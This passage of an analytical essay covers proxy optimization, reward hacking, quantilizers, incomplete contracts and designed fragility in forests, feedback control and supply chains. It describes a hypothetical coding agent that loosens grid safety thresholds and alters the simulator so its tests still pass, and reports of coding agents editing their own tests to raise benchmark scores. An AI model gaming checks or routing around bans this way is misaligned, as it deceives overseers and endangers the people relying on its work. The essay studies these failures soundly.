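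In one traffic simulation, an agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many highway cars kept moving fast, but it also raised average commute time because the merging car was stuck. This looks like claim (b), since the omission did no harm until the agent was capable enough to use it. A smooth curve fitted to the smaller agents' results would not have predicted the change.

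More recent evidence is less alarming over the range it covers. Gui and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with 13 trained reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In only six of the 65 combinations were the answers in the top eighth by score worse than average, and all six involved programming. One reward model did best with two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as there was a second answer to choose from, and the worst of them lost 17 points. The amount of damage in these cases depended on the size of the search, but most reward models did not cause such damage with the same amount of search.

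Gui and colleagues also ran simulations with heavy-tailed errors, varying the thickness of the tails. The true value clearly declined within 512 candidates when the tails were thickest, but it was still rising at 512 with one of the thinner tails, although the theory implies that it would eventually fall. A stronger correlation between proxy and goal delayed the decline without removing its cause. A flaw confined to the top one in 10,000 scores will therefore rarely show up in a test with 32 candidates, or even 512, but may dominate the results when someone searches 100,000.

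### Stopping early

If the damage comes late, an optimizer that stops early may avoid most of it. In the recommendation example, suppose the system had stopped once another step would add less than 1 to the proxy. Diversity and well-being would both have ended at 3, the same level at which the designers' floor held them, and the system would still have achieved about two thirds of the possible gain in the proxy.

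Early stopping limits how much slack an optimizer removes, but the order of the search determines which slack is lost. If each step removes a little of everything, some of every buffer remains. But a planner who works through a list one item at a time and stops halfway has removed all the slack from half the items. If the list starts with the most expensive stock, the first buffers to go may be the ones the company most needs.

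One also has to know when to stop. Gui and colleagues use half of their data to estimate whether the top-scoring answers are worse than average. If so, they cap N and check the cap on the other half. Across all 65 combinations, this method raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. In the six bad combinations, it raised correctness by 9.2 points, about the same as picking at random among high scorers instead of always taking the top one.

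The method needs true outcomes, which are quick to get for programs that either pass their tests or fail. But if a buffer protects against a delay that happens on average once in 400 days, a company would have to wait about 1,200 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one delay.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the point where optimization turns harmful cannot be predicted. They still want to limit optimization in general-purpose AI systems, by stopping training early or restricting model size. They consider the strong form a plausible default for such systems, although they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions. The results of Gui and colleagues suggest that harm is not the default at modest levels of search, but do not rule it out at much higher levels. The case for a limit is stronger where the harm would be irreversible. If the limit is unnecessary,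 the system loses whatever it would have gained from further optimization.

### Staying close to a baseline

Another approach penalizes the optimizer for departing from a baseline policy, such as what an experienced planner would have done. Developers of language models commonly reduce the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model without improving the gold score, so in their experiments it worked much like early stopping.

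This protection can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that one plan in a million under the baseline would strip every buffer, but that it mistakenly gets an enormous score. An optimizer could follow the baseline 99 percent of the time and pick this plan the other 1 percent. Its KL divergence from the baseline would be only about 0.08, far less than for ordinary best-of-ten selection. Under a power law the scores have no ceiling, so the plan's score can be large enough to outweigh the penalty even if the optimizer picks it only 1 percent of the time. Under a bell curve, high scores become rare so quickly that the penalty for reaching them grows faster than the gain. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that with heavy-tailed rewards there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

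*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a stricter limit. A quantilizer ranks the actions that the baseline might produce and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by how likely each was under the baseline. With *q* at 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. The one-in-a-million plan can reach a probability of at most one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 in the previous example. Expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody thought of, is at most 1/*q* times what it was under the baseline.

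When there are slips, picking at random from the top 1 percent of 10,000 stock proposals gives an average true value of about $1,700, compared with $100 for taking the highest estimate. Without slips, the averages are about $1,900 and $2,700, so random picking gives up about $800 in return for protection against slips.

A quantilizer protects only what the baseline protects. If the experienced planner kept too little stock, the quantilizer will too, and if the planner's choices already carried an appreciable risk of disaster, that risk may become 100 times as high.

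Small steps can also add up. Suppose the old planner cut the spare stock by one day's worth in one week out of ten, and otherwise left it alone. A quantilizer with *q* at 10 percent that ranks each week's actions by storage cost can make the cut every week. Each cut is one the old planner might well have made, but after ten weeks ten days of stock are gone. Ranking whole ten-week plans would prevent this, because the old planner had only a one in 10 billion chance of making ten cuts in a row, and the quantilizer can raise that chance at most tenfold. But the company would then have to commit to each plan for ten weeks or decide in advance how to respond to news.

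## Can every needed protection be specified in advance?

Early stopping and quantilizers limit an optimizer without anyone having to say which margins matter. A company whose planner had just sold the spare pump parts would probably take a more direct approach and forbid it to sell spare parts again.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why a ban may not work for long. An optimizer picks an option because it scores well. If people forbid that option, similar ones probably score nearly as well for the same reasons, so the optimizer may switch to one that differs just enough to escape the ban. In Arbital's example, an AI system with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. After further bans, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade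 people to take heroin voluntarily. Some of the bans seem to work until the system becomes more capable and sees options it had missed.

### One buffer and three patches

The planner could also remove most of the spare stock on the 300 pallets if its only goal is still to cut storage costs. Suppose the company now requires 300 pallets of pump parts in stock just before each delivery. The planner leaves one layer of boxes on each pallet instead of five, because one layer is the smallest load that the stock system counts as a pallet. Storage falls from $150 to $30 a day, but the stock would last little more than half a day if a truck were late.

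The company adds a second rule requiring every pallet to carry a full load. This restores the buffer until the planner is allowed to rent space elsewhere. A depot three days' drive away charges 20 cents a pallet, so the planner moves the stock there and pays $60 a day. If a truck is three days late, the spare parts reach the warehouse no sooner than the truck.

The third rule is that the full pallets must stay in the company's own building. This works until the planner learns to negotiate with other firms. It then sells a neighbouring firm the right to take half of the spare stock in an emergency, for a fee that covers half the storage bill. But both firms buy from the same supplier, so they will usually run short together, leaving the company with a day and a half of cover instead of three days.

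The patches helped somewhat by reducing how much the planner could save. Selling the stock had saved $150 a day, while the later tricks saved $120, $90 and $75. If the tricks run out, or start to cost more than they save, the buffer is safe. But the savings won't necessarily keep shrinking, because a more capable planner may find a trick that saves more than the last one.

Arbital expects patching to fail when the system chooses actions by their results, the domain is too rich for people to list every variant of a banned option, and the system has no exact test of what people want. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough, because if the rules forbid the centre square, no other square is a close substitute. Chess is rich, but a program can recognize a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. A warehouse is as open to variants as chess, and a system working there has no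 exact test of what people want.

Something similar happened in a naval wargame tournament whose rules made each fleet hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, away from the battle. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, suggested using warships as the tenders and swapping them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers slowed these swaps from 1982 on. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

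Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. The company could let the planner choose delivery dates and nothing else, leaving the 300 pallets as they are. That would block all three tricks and many that nobody has thought of, but it would also block unforeseen improvements. In the comments under the article, someone addressed as Paul agrees with most of the analysis but draws a different conclusion. He thinks a goal with ad hoc penalties attached is so plainly unworkable that reasonable developers will look for another kind of design.

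### Learning the rule behind the patches

A person who had read the company's first two rules could have guessed the third, and one proposal is to have AI systems make this kind of inference. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the same thing happens with each colour. The robot could instead treat the patches as examples and infer what general behaviour they are meant to prevent. In the warehouse, the patches suggest that the company wants to be able to ship from its own stock for three days when a delivery fails. A planner that had inferred this would have turned down the deal with the neighbouring firm.

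However, a few examples can fit many rules. The three patches could fit the rule "protect the pump parts", which would leave the backup generator and the standby driver unprotected. The proposal is meant to support much wider inferences, such as learning a rule against imprisoning small children from patches about other things, but it does not specify how many examples that would take or how varied they would have to be.

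The system could also learn the wrong lesson. Managers write patches only for the tricks they notice, so the examples also fit the rule "don't let the manager notice." Preferring the simplest rule doesn't solve this, because the simplest rule may be the unwanted one. According to Arbital, a set of labeled examples probably couldn't cover everything people care about. The word "poisonous" seems simple to people because they already have the concept, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated.

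### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy try to quantify the difficulty. In the paper's hypothetical about slack, an electricity company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent's proxy objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid can now run closer to failure, with a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

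The company could forbid changes to the thresholds. But the agent might then average each reading over a longer period, so that brief spikes no longer cause a shutdown. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a failure once somebody has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They also point out that an agent making random changes would struggle to get a harmful one accepted. The hypothetical therefore fits claim (b), in which the harm comes from power and an omission together.

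In their mathematical model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything the coding agent will ever read or log. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to a proxy.

A safety threshold separates acceptable results from catastrophic ones and lies between two levels of performance. The upper level is the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues picture a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower level is the best result, by the designer's standards, that a highly capable agent achieves when it pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. "Catastrophe" is a technical term for an average result below the threshold.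 If the designer sets the threshold at the upper level, an agent only slightly worse than a useless one counts as catastrophic.

The main theorem says that a proxy can keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold only if

information in the proxy ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If this chance differs between outcomes, *p* is the highest one. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins, where the first lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and the second with probability equal to the lower level plus half the standard deviation of the true reward there.

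*D* measures how hard it is to specify a safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, specifying a safe one takes about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 1,000 possibilities. The other factor, 1/*p*, reflects how many safe outcomes the designer must specify. Many will turn out to be impossible in the environment the agent encounters, so the designer needs a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the plan needs about a million alternatives.

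Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could supply that much, which is about the size of a novel in plain text. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

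However, *D* depends on the bits needed to find any safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to fully describe one. It reaches terabytes only if about one in 2 to the power of several trillion histories is safe. This is conceivable, since most possible data streams are noise. In the theorem, the answer depends on two factors, but Marklund and colleagues do not estimate either from data, so their claim that the amount is prohibitive rests on their judgment of both.

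### When one outcome reveals something about another

The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learned how much the company loses when a truck is 72 hours late would learn nothing about the loss at 73 hours. People don't reason this way about deliveries. The assumption raises the bound because nothing the designer says about one outcome helps the agent infer the reward for another.

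Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem. They sort outcomes into unconnected groups, and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound has the same form, but *p* becomes the chance that a capable agent could reach the group as a whole. They argue that this may not help much. If similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and 1/*p* stays in the millions or billions.

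The bound is much smaller under the opposite assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is 63 percent, so 1/*p* falls from a million to about 1.6, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases presumably lie between the two assumptions. For example, "customers get their parts on time" is a broad group of outcomes that a company can reach through many suppliers and routes, some of which fail together.

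The second theorem also assumes that everyone already knows the groups, that is, which outcomes people would treat as alike. That knowledge is much of what the planner lacked when it swapped full pallets for nearly empty ones.

Both theorems concern an agent with unlimited capabilities. In a third result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the agent weighs the proxy against a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and penalty lets the agent do better than any uninformed policy. Where the first theorem applies and the designer can supply too little information, an unlimited agent would fall below the safety threshold, so limited optimization can work better than either no optimization or full optimization.

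The third result holds only if policies that looked equally good in advance can turn out to differ. Suppose two suppliers seemed equally reliable when the company wrote the proxy. An agent that has since learned which one delivers on time can move some orders to it, and even a crude proxy can lead the agent to do so. The theorem shows only that a suitable combination exists, not how to find it, and the gain may be tiny.

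All three results assume that the designer sets the objective once. Marklund and colleagues expect better results if the designer keeps correcting it, and if the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

### Why contracts leave contingencies out

Contracts between businesses have gaps too. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) attributes some of them to the difficulty of proof. A buyer and a supplier may both foresee that worn machinery could slow production, but be unable to describe this precisely enough for a court to tell later whether it had happened.

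Another difficulty is that thinking of contingencies takes effort. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, describes parties who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". He distinguishes contingencies that are foreseeable from those that somebody has foreseen. Anyone could foresee that the price of oil might rise, but two firms can still sign a contract without thinking of it.

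He also shows that contracts can be too complete. Suppose a standard contract has a 10 percent chance of being wrong for the buyer. The mismatch would cost the buyer $100,000, and the supplier could fix it for $20,000. If the two renegotiate and split the $80,000 gain equally, the buyer ends up $60,000 worse off than with the right contract, but the two firms together lose only the $20,000 repair cost. The expected loss is $6,000 for the buyer and $2,000 for the pair. The buyer may therefore spend more on lawyers to look for the problem in advance than the two firms together would save by finding it, although the supplier's discount on the standard contract weakens this incentive. Similarly, a company could spend more on listing protections than the protections are worth.

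Tirole's model also covers a seller who meets the letter of a contract in a way that costs less but serves the buyer worse, much as the planner did with its nearly empty pallets. The buyer then has to renegotiate to get what the contract was meant to provide.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether events the parties cannot describe in advance need to matter. If the parties can estimate their possible gains and losses, and how likely each is, they can write the contract in terms of those amounts and fill in the physical details later. For example, a supply contract could limit the buyer's loss from missed deliveries without mentioning the fires that might cause them. The result depends on certain conditions, including that the parties can commit not to renegotiate or are risk-averse. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds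 with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

A charge for unfilled orders applies to shortages caused by a plant fire, even if the objective never mentions fires. But the planner can weigh that charge properly only if it forecasts how often supplies will fail for any reason.

### How courts and customs fill the gaps

Contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts supply missing terms. Schwartz and Scott (2020), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, describe a small set of rules that courts can apply with almost no knowledge of the business. Under the market damages rule, for instance, a court needs to know only the difference between the market price and the contract price. If a supplier fails to deliver pump parts contracted at $500 a pallet and the market price has risen to $650, the buyer gets $150 a pallet.

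Courts can also fill gaps in a contract by looking for what the parties intended. The international principles in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* call for an appropriate term where an important one is missing, in light of the parties' intention, the contract's purpose, good faith and reasonableness. According to commentary from Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of commercial law, intention comes first, and the other factors matter only if it is unclear. But a California appeal ruling published by Justia holds that a court cannot supply an omitted term without some sign of what the parties would have agreed.

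Schwartz and Scott report that the people who drafted general rules for commerce lacked the local knowledge to write efficient ones for each trade, so they supplied broad standards instead. They add that businesses sometimes put standards in their own contracts, but only alongside specific terms from which a court can infer their goals. This suggests giving the planner both the three patches and the instruction to "keep a prudent reserve." The patches are easy to get around and the instruction is vague, but each makes the other more useful.

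However, a court usually acts after the loss, and often by awarding money. Money may be enough for a warehouse, but it is a poor substitute for spare oxygen in a hospital. To preserve a buffer, whoever is about to remove it has to supply the missing protection before acting.

People often respect protections that nobody specified, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates with a vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way, but a worker paid only for moving boxes will walk around it. She knows that her employer, a court or other people would hold her responsible for breaking it, and she might feel guilty even if nobody did. In effect, her contract contains an implied term that protects the vase.

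Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way to align AI systems with human goals will need similar outside support. The system would have to predict how a community would judge an action in context, and count predicted condemnation against the action. They consider programming the community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer varies too much with the situation. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care if it breaks a vase, unless the vase is sacred.

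They also draw on economic research about jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Paying teachers according to test scores can lead them to put less effort into teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Removing the planner's bonus for lower storage costs might similarly protect the spare stock if the planner is a person who also cares about late orders. A program whose only goal is to reduce storage costs would make the same plan whether each dollar saved counted for one point or a tenth of a point.

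### Systems trained on human judgment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about robots whose designers specify the rewards. A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing as well as from people's ratings, so it may have learned that movers avoid vases without anyone stating the rule. It may also have a good idea of which outcomes people treat as alike, a possibility that the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues rules out. If so, one patch might replace many.

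Marklund and colleagues say that their results also cover proxies learned from people's choices. A choice between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so a million choices supply at most a million bits about what people want, a quarter of the 4 million bits required in the example. But the text a language model learns from also contains information about what people value, and there is far more of it than there are ratings.

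Gui and colleagues' tests of reward models give this idea some support, because the learned judgments usually held up under a modest amount of search. But those tests measured whether answers were correct, which is easier to judge than whether a plan respects an unstated wish. Marklund and colleagues, however, cite recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests of their own code to improve their benchmark results, although the agents had presumably encountered the idea that this is cheating. Learning what people would condemn is therefore not enough, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat giving that knowledge weight in decisions as a separate task.

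Buffers are also harder to recognize than vases, because often only the people who keep them know their purpose. If raters compare two plans that fill every order in an ordinary week, many will prefer the cheaper one. A system that fills gaps as people do would then sell the stock, as many human managers have. It could first ask the warehouse staff what the pallets are for, which would take little effort, but it would do so only if it suspected that they had a purpose.

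## Can a system be fragile when its objective counts the losses?

Most of the failures so far began with an objective that left out something people cared about. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle argue that designs can be fragile even when their objective includes the losses. They use the term for systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite a known hazard. These systems cope with the disturbances they were tuned for, but a small flaw or an unexpected disturbance can cause large losses.

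Their main example is a forest on a square grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. A firebreak, which is a line of empty cells, stops the fire, but each of those cells could have held a tree. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees after the fire, so every burnt tree lowers it. A designer who knows how likely a spark is to hit each cell looks for the layout with the highest expected yield.

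Optimization greatly reduces the losses from expected sparks. When trees grow at random, the yield rises with density only up to a critical point. Beyond that point, one connected cluster spreads across the forest, and a single spark can burn the whole cluster. A designer can plant far more densely by separating the trees into compact patches. Even a simple program that added one tree at a time, always in the spot that raised the expected yield most, achieved yields above 0.9 on a 32-by-32 grid. The average fire in such a forest is also much smaller than in a random forest of the same density.

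But the designed forest has weaknesses that a random one lacks. One tree in the wrong place can bridge a firebreak and let the fire spread to the next patch. The layout also depends on a forecast of where sparks will land. Carlson and Doyle stress that their model is not a realistic picture of any particular system. They see similar weaknesses elsewhere, though, for example in computer networks that keep working after losing a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

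### Where the firebreaks go

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best layout for a smooth version of the forest. Suppose a patch has area *s*, and *p* is the chance per unit of area that the spark lands there. A spark burns the whole patch, so the expected loss per unit of area is *ps*. Larger patches need less firebreak per unit of area, because a patch's edge grows only with the square root of its area. The firebreaks cost 2*ag*/√*s* per unit of area, where *a* is the price of a unit of firebreak and *g* depends on the patch's shape. The designer chooses *s* to minimize

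*ps* + 2*ag*/√*s*,

and the minimum is at *s* = (*ag*/*p*)^(2/3). In *d* dimensions the exponent is *d*/(*d* + 1).

A place where sparks seem 1,000 times less likely therefore gets a patch 100 times larger. Fires there would be 100 times larger but 1,000 times rarer, so the average loss per unit of area is a tenth of the loss in the riskier place. The large patches are sensible by the designer's standard, because moving a stretch of firebreak there from the risky area would increase the total expected loss.

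The same economy produces a heavy tail of large fires, even if the chance of a spark falls off as quickly as a bell curve. In two dimensions, fires above a given size are about 2.8 times as common as fires above twice that size. Newman and colleagues note that real forest fire records have an even heavier tail, with a ratio of only about 1.4. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, attribute the difference to the scarcity of firebreaks. A version of the model with few firebreaks produces the heavier tail and fits the wildfire data well.

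### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose a forest of 10,000 hectares has equal northern and southern halves, and its designer believes that a spark is 1,000 times more likely to land in the south than in the north. The designer has enough firebreak to divide the south into 500 patches of 10 hectares and the north into 5 patches of 1,000 hectares. The table compares this layout with two others that use the same total length of firebreak.

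| Designer's belief about sparks | Patch size in the south | Patch size in the north | Average loss if the forecast is right | Average loss if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is certain | 10 ha | 1,000 ha | 11 ha | 505 ha |
| There is a 10 percent chance that sparks fall evenly | 16 ha | 110 ha | 16 ha | 63 ha |
| Sparks certainly fall evenly | 33 ha | 33 ha | 33 ha | 33 ha |

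The first layout is the best of the three if the forecast is right, and by far the worst if it is wrong. Carlson and Doyle describe the same reversal in their model. When a forest is designed for sparks that follow a bell curve but they fall evenly instead, large fires become more common than small ones.

Most of the fragility came from treating the forecast as certain. When the designer gives an even spread of sparks a 10 percent chance, as in the second row of the table, the loss from a wrong forecast falls from 505 hectares to 63, and the result when the forecast is right is about 5 hectares worse. So although the designer's objective counts every burnt hectare, the example gives little support to claim (a), that power alone produces fragility.

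The designer's capability still contributed to the fragility. A less capable designer who could only space the firebreaks evenly would lose 33 hectares in either case. Being able to tailor the layout reduces the average loss to 11 hectares but makes the result depend on the forecast. In this example, a designer who wanted to limit the loss in the worse of the two cases would also choose the even layout. Carlson and Doyle mention a common engineering remedy, backing off from the peak yield by planting less densely.

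### Paying to avoid the largest fires

Large fires remain possible even with a perfect forecast. A designer who maximizes average yield treats the loss of half the forest as exactly five times as bad as the loss of a tenth. Newman and colleagues replaced yield with a measure of utility that gives large losses more weight:

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^α / α,

where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, maximizing utility is the same as maximizing yield. Lower values of α make the designer more averse to risk. At α = −3, losing half the forest is about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth, losing nine tenths is about 2,700 times as bad, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

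The risk-averse designer accepts more small fires in exchange for fewer disastrous ones. Newman and colleagues found that this cuts off the heavy tail of the fire-size distribution, and that for any α below zero, the chance of a fire approaches zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. At α = −5, the fires follow the original power law over only about a fifth of the range of sizes.

In simulations on a 128-by-128 grid with sparks spread according to a bell curve, this protection lowered the average yield only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5. The designer's search and information stayed the same, so the change in the objective made the difference. If people want to avoid ruin as well as lose few trees on average, average yield is a proxy that omits part of what they want, even though it counts every tree.

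Newman and colleagues warn that risk aversion could reduce yield more where firebreaks are expensive, or in other models of this type. They also conjecture that, by shrinking the largest patches, it protects against gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks, but they did not test this.

In the 10,000-hectare example, that extra protection would be slight. With α = −3, the northern patches would shrink only from 1,000 to about 800 hectares, and evenly spread sparks would still burn about 400 hectares on average. This kind of risk aversion doesn't matter much here because losing a tenth of the forest is far from ruin. Allowing for a little doubt about the forecast protected the forest far better.

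### A trade-off that no objective removes

Better objectives and forecasts cannot remove every sensitivity. Many systems deal with disturbances by feedback, measuring an error and acting to correct it. A warehouse does this when it orders more pump parts after its stock falls. Feedback can make some disturbances worse, because a correction that arrives late may push in the wrong direction.

Engineers measure this at each frequency, from slow drifts to rapid swings. The sensitivity *S* at a frequency ω is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that, under certain conditions,

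∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. If feedback halves disturbances over one band of frequencies, it could double them over another band of the same width or amplify them by 19 percent over a band four times as wide.

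The formula applies to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2025) also requires the loop's response to have at least two more poles than zeros, so doubling a high frequency cuts the response to roughly a quarter or less. *Principles of feedback design* (Chen) notes that practical mechanical systems usually respond weakly to rapid signals. If the response fades more slowly than the condition requires, feedback can reduce disturbances more than it amplifies them. If the system is unstable without feedback, the trade-off gets worse.

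By itself, Bode's integral may be a mild limit, because a controller could spread the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) analyses a case where the controller cannot do this. In glycolysis, a cell breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of its activity. The early steps consume two molecules of ATP and the later steps produce four, so a cell that runs short of ATP has less of what it needs to make more. High levels of ATP provide feedback by slowing an early enzyme.

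In the simplest version of the model, if the cell's demand for ATP rises and stays higher, the ATP level settles below normal by an amount proportional to 1/(*h* − 1), where *h* is the strength of the feedback. Stronger feedback reduces this shortfall, but the system is stable only if *h* − 1 is less than *k*, the speed of the later reactions. With *k* at 3, raising *h* from 2 to 3 halves the shortfall, but ATP swings more before it settles. At *h* = 4, the system reaches the limit of stability and ATP keeps oscillating.

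More complicated feedback cannot remove the trade-off. Chandra and colleagues prove that a version of Bode's integral holds for every linear controller that keeps the cell stable and uses no information about the future. Because the pathway needs its own product to run, most of the amplification must also fall within a limited range of low frequencies.

A cell can ease the limit by making more enzyme or a more efficient one. Doubling *k* to 6 in this way would halve the smallest possible error. Extra enzyme works like slack, and a second feedback on a later enzyme has a similar effect but requires more complex machinery. Information about the future can also ease the limit. Chandra and colleagues give the example of daily rhythms, which let organisms prepare for predictable changes. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017) extends the analysis to longer pathways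 and finds that robustness is harder to achieve as the number of intermediate reactions grows, although each enzyme can then be simpler.

Living cells seem to stay well away from the limit. Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst conditions in yeast. They grew it in ethanol, which lowers the levels of some of the relevant enzymes, then starved it briefly and switched it to glucose without oxygen. In some cells, the level of a molecule related to glycolysis fluctuated before settling, but no single cell kept oscillating. Earlier experiments had found sustained oscillations in cell extracts and dense cell suspensions. The yeast results are consistent with the model but do not directly measure the trade-off.

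Bode's integral doesn't support claim (a), because the trade-off exists for weak and strong controllers alike. *h* is a design choice, and an optimizer can choose which disturbances the feedback amplifies. If its objective counts only slow changes in demand, a stronger optimizer may suppress those further and make faster swings worse, as in claim (b). If the objective counts every frequency, the optimizer will tend to put the amplification at frequencies where it forecasts few disturbances, so the result again depends on the forecast.

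### Many owners of one forest

So far a single designer has controlled the whole forest. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides it among owners who each maximize the value of their own surviving trees minus the cost of planting. Fire can spread from one plot to the next, but no owner counts the neighbours' losses.

They begin with a forest in a single row, where lightning is equally likely to strike any cell. Suppose the row has 10,000 cells and planting a tree costs half of what a surviving tree is worth. A single owner would leave a gap after about every 70 trees. If every cell has a different owner, each owner plants if their own tree's chance of surviving justifies its cost. The gaps can then be about 2,500 to 5,000 trees apart. At 2,500, the owners together gain about half as much as the single owner. At 5,000, every tree has a 50 percent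 chance of burning, so the owners' combined gain is zero.

Vorobeychik and colleagues then simulated a 128-by-128 grid divided equally among 1 to 16,384 owners. The largest fires grew as the number of owners increased. When planting was free, the combined yield fell only slightly at first, especially when lightning was widely spread, but then dropped sharply and was close to zero at 4,096 owners. When each of the 16,384 cells had its own owner, nearly everyone planted, and the forest had no firebreaks.

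When lightning moved to a different part of the grid, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners suffered less from the change than the single owner's forest did. These owners had built firebreaks around their own plots to keep out fires from next door, even where the single owner had left large unbroken patches, so the firebreaks had little relation to the original pattern of lightning. They took up land that the single owner would have planted, but they became useful when the forecast turned out to be wrong, although nobody had built them for that purpose.

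Adding a fine for each tree to the owners' objective did not work well. A small fine helped considerably when every cell had its own owner, but raising it further added little. With 4 to 64 owners, fines did not help and sometimes reduced the combined yield. A uniform fine discourages planting everywhere, but the damage depends on where the gaps are.

### Supply chains near a threshold

Supply chains also divide control among many parties. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model firms that need several specialized inputs, each with a few possible suppliers. A firm can produce only if at least one supplier of each input can deliver it, and the same condition applies to its suppliers, all the way up the chain.

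Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A supplier is useful only if it can produce, which has probability *r*, and if its relationship with the buyer works, which has probability *x*. The chance that both suppliers of an input fail is (1 − *xr*)². In a very deep chain, the share of firms that can produce must then satisfy

*r* = [1 − (1 − *xr*)²]².

This equation has a solution above zero only if *x* is at least 27/32, or about 84.4 percent. When each relationship has an 85 percent chance of working, about 86 percent of firms can produce. When the chance falls to 84 percent, production collapses throughout the chain.

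This close to the threshold, the collapse takes dozens of layers to develop. For a firm with five layers of suppliers above it, the same drop from 85 to 84 percent only lowers its chance of being able to produce from about 90 to 87 percent. Elliott and colleagues' sharpest results therefore apply to much deeper chains than this one.

Firms can invest in stronger relationships, for instance by writing better contracts or finding ways to anticipate delays. Each firm weighs the cost against its own profit from being able to produce. If output is worth little compared with the cost of relationships, firms invest nothing, and if it is worth a great deal, they invest enough to stay safely above the threshold. But for a range of values in between, Elliott and colleagues prove that firms in very deep chains invest just enough to end up at the threshold. Their proof covers firms with three or more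 inputs, and numerical checks suggest that the result holds for two.

Firms stop strengthening their supplier relationships near the threshold because a small general improvement there makes every supplier much more reliable. A firm with reliable suppliers gains less from stronger relationships, so it cuts back. The chain can still absorb separate accidents, such as a fire at one factory or a strike at another, but not a small shock that weakens every relationship at once, such as tighter credit or a backlog in the commercial courts.

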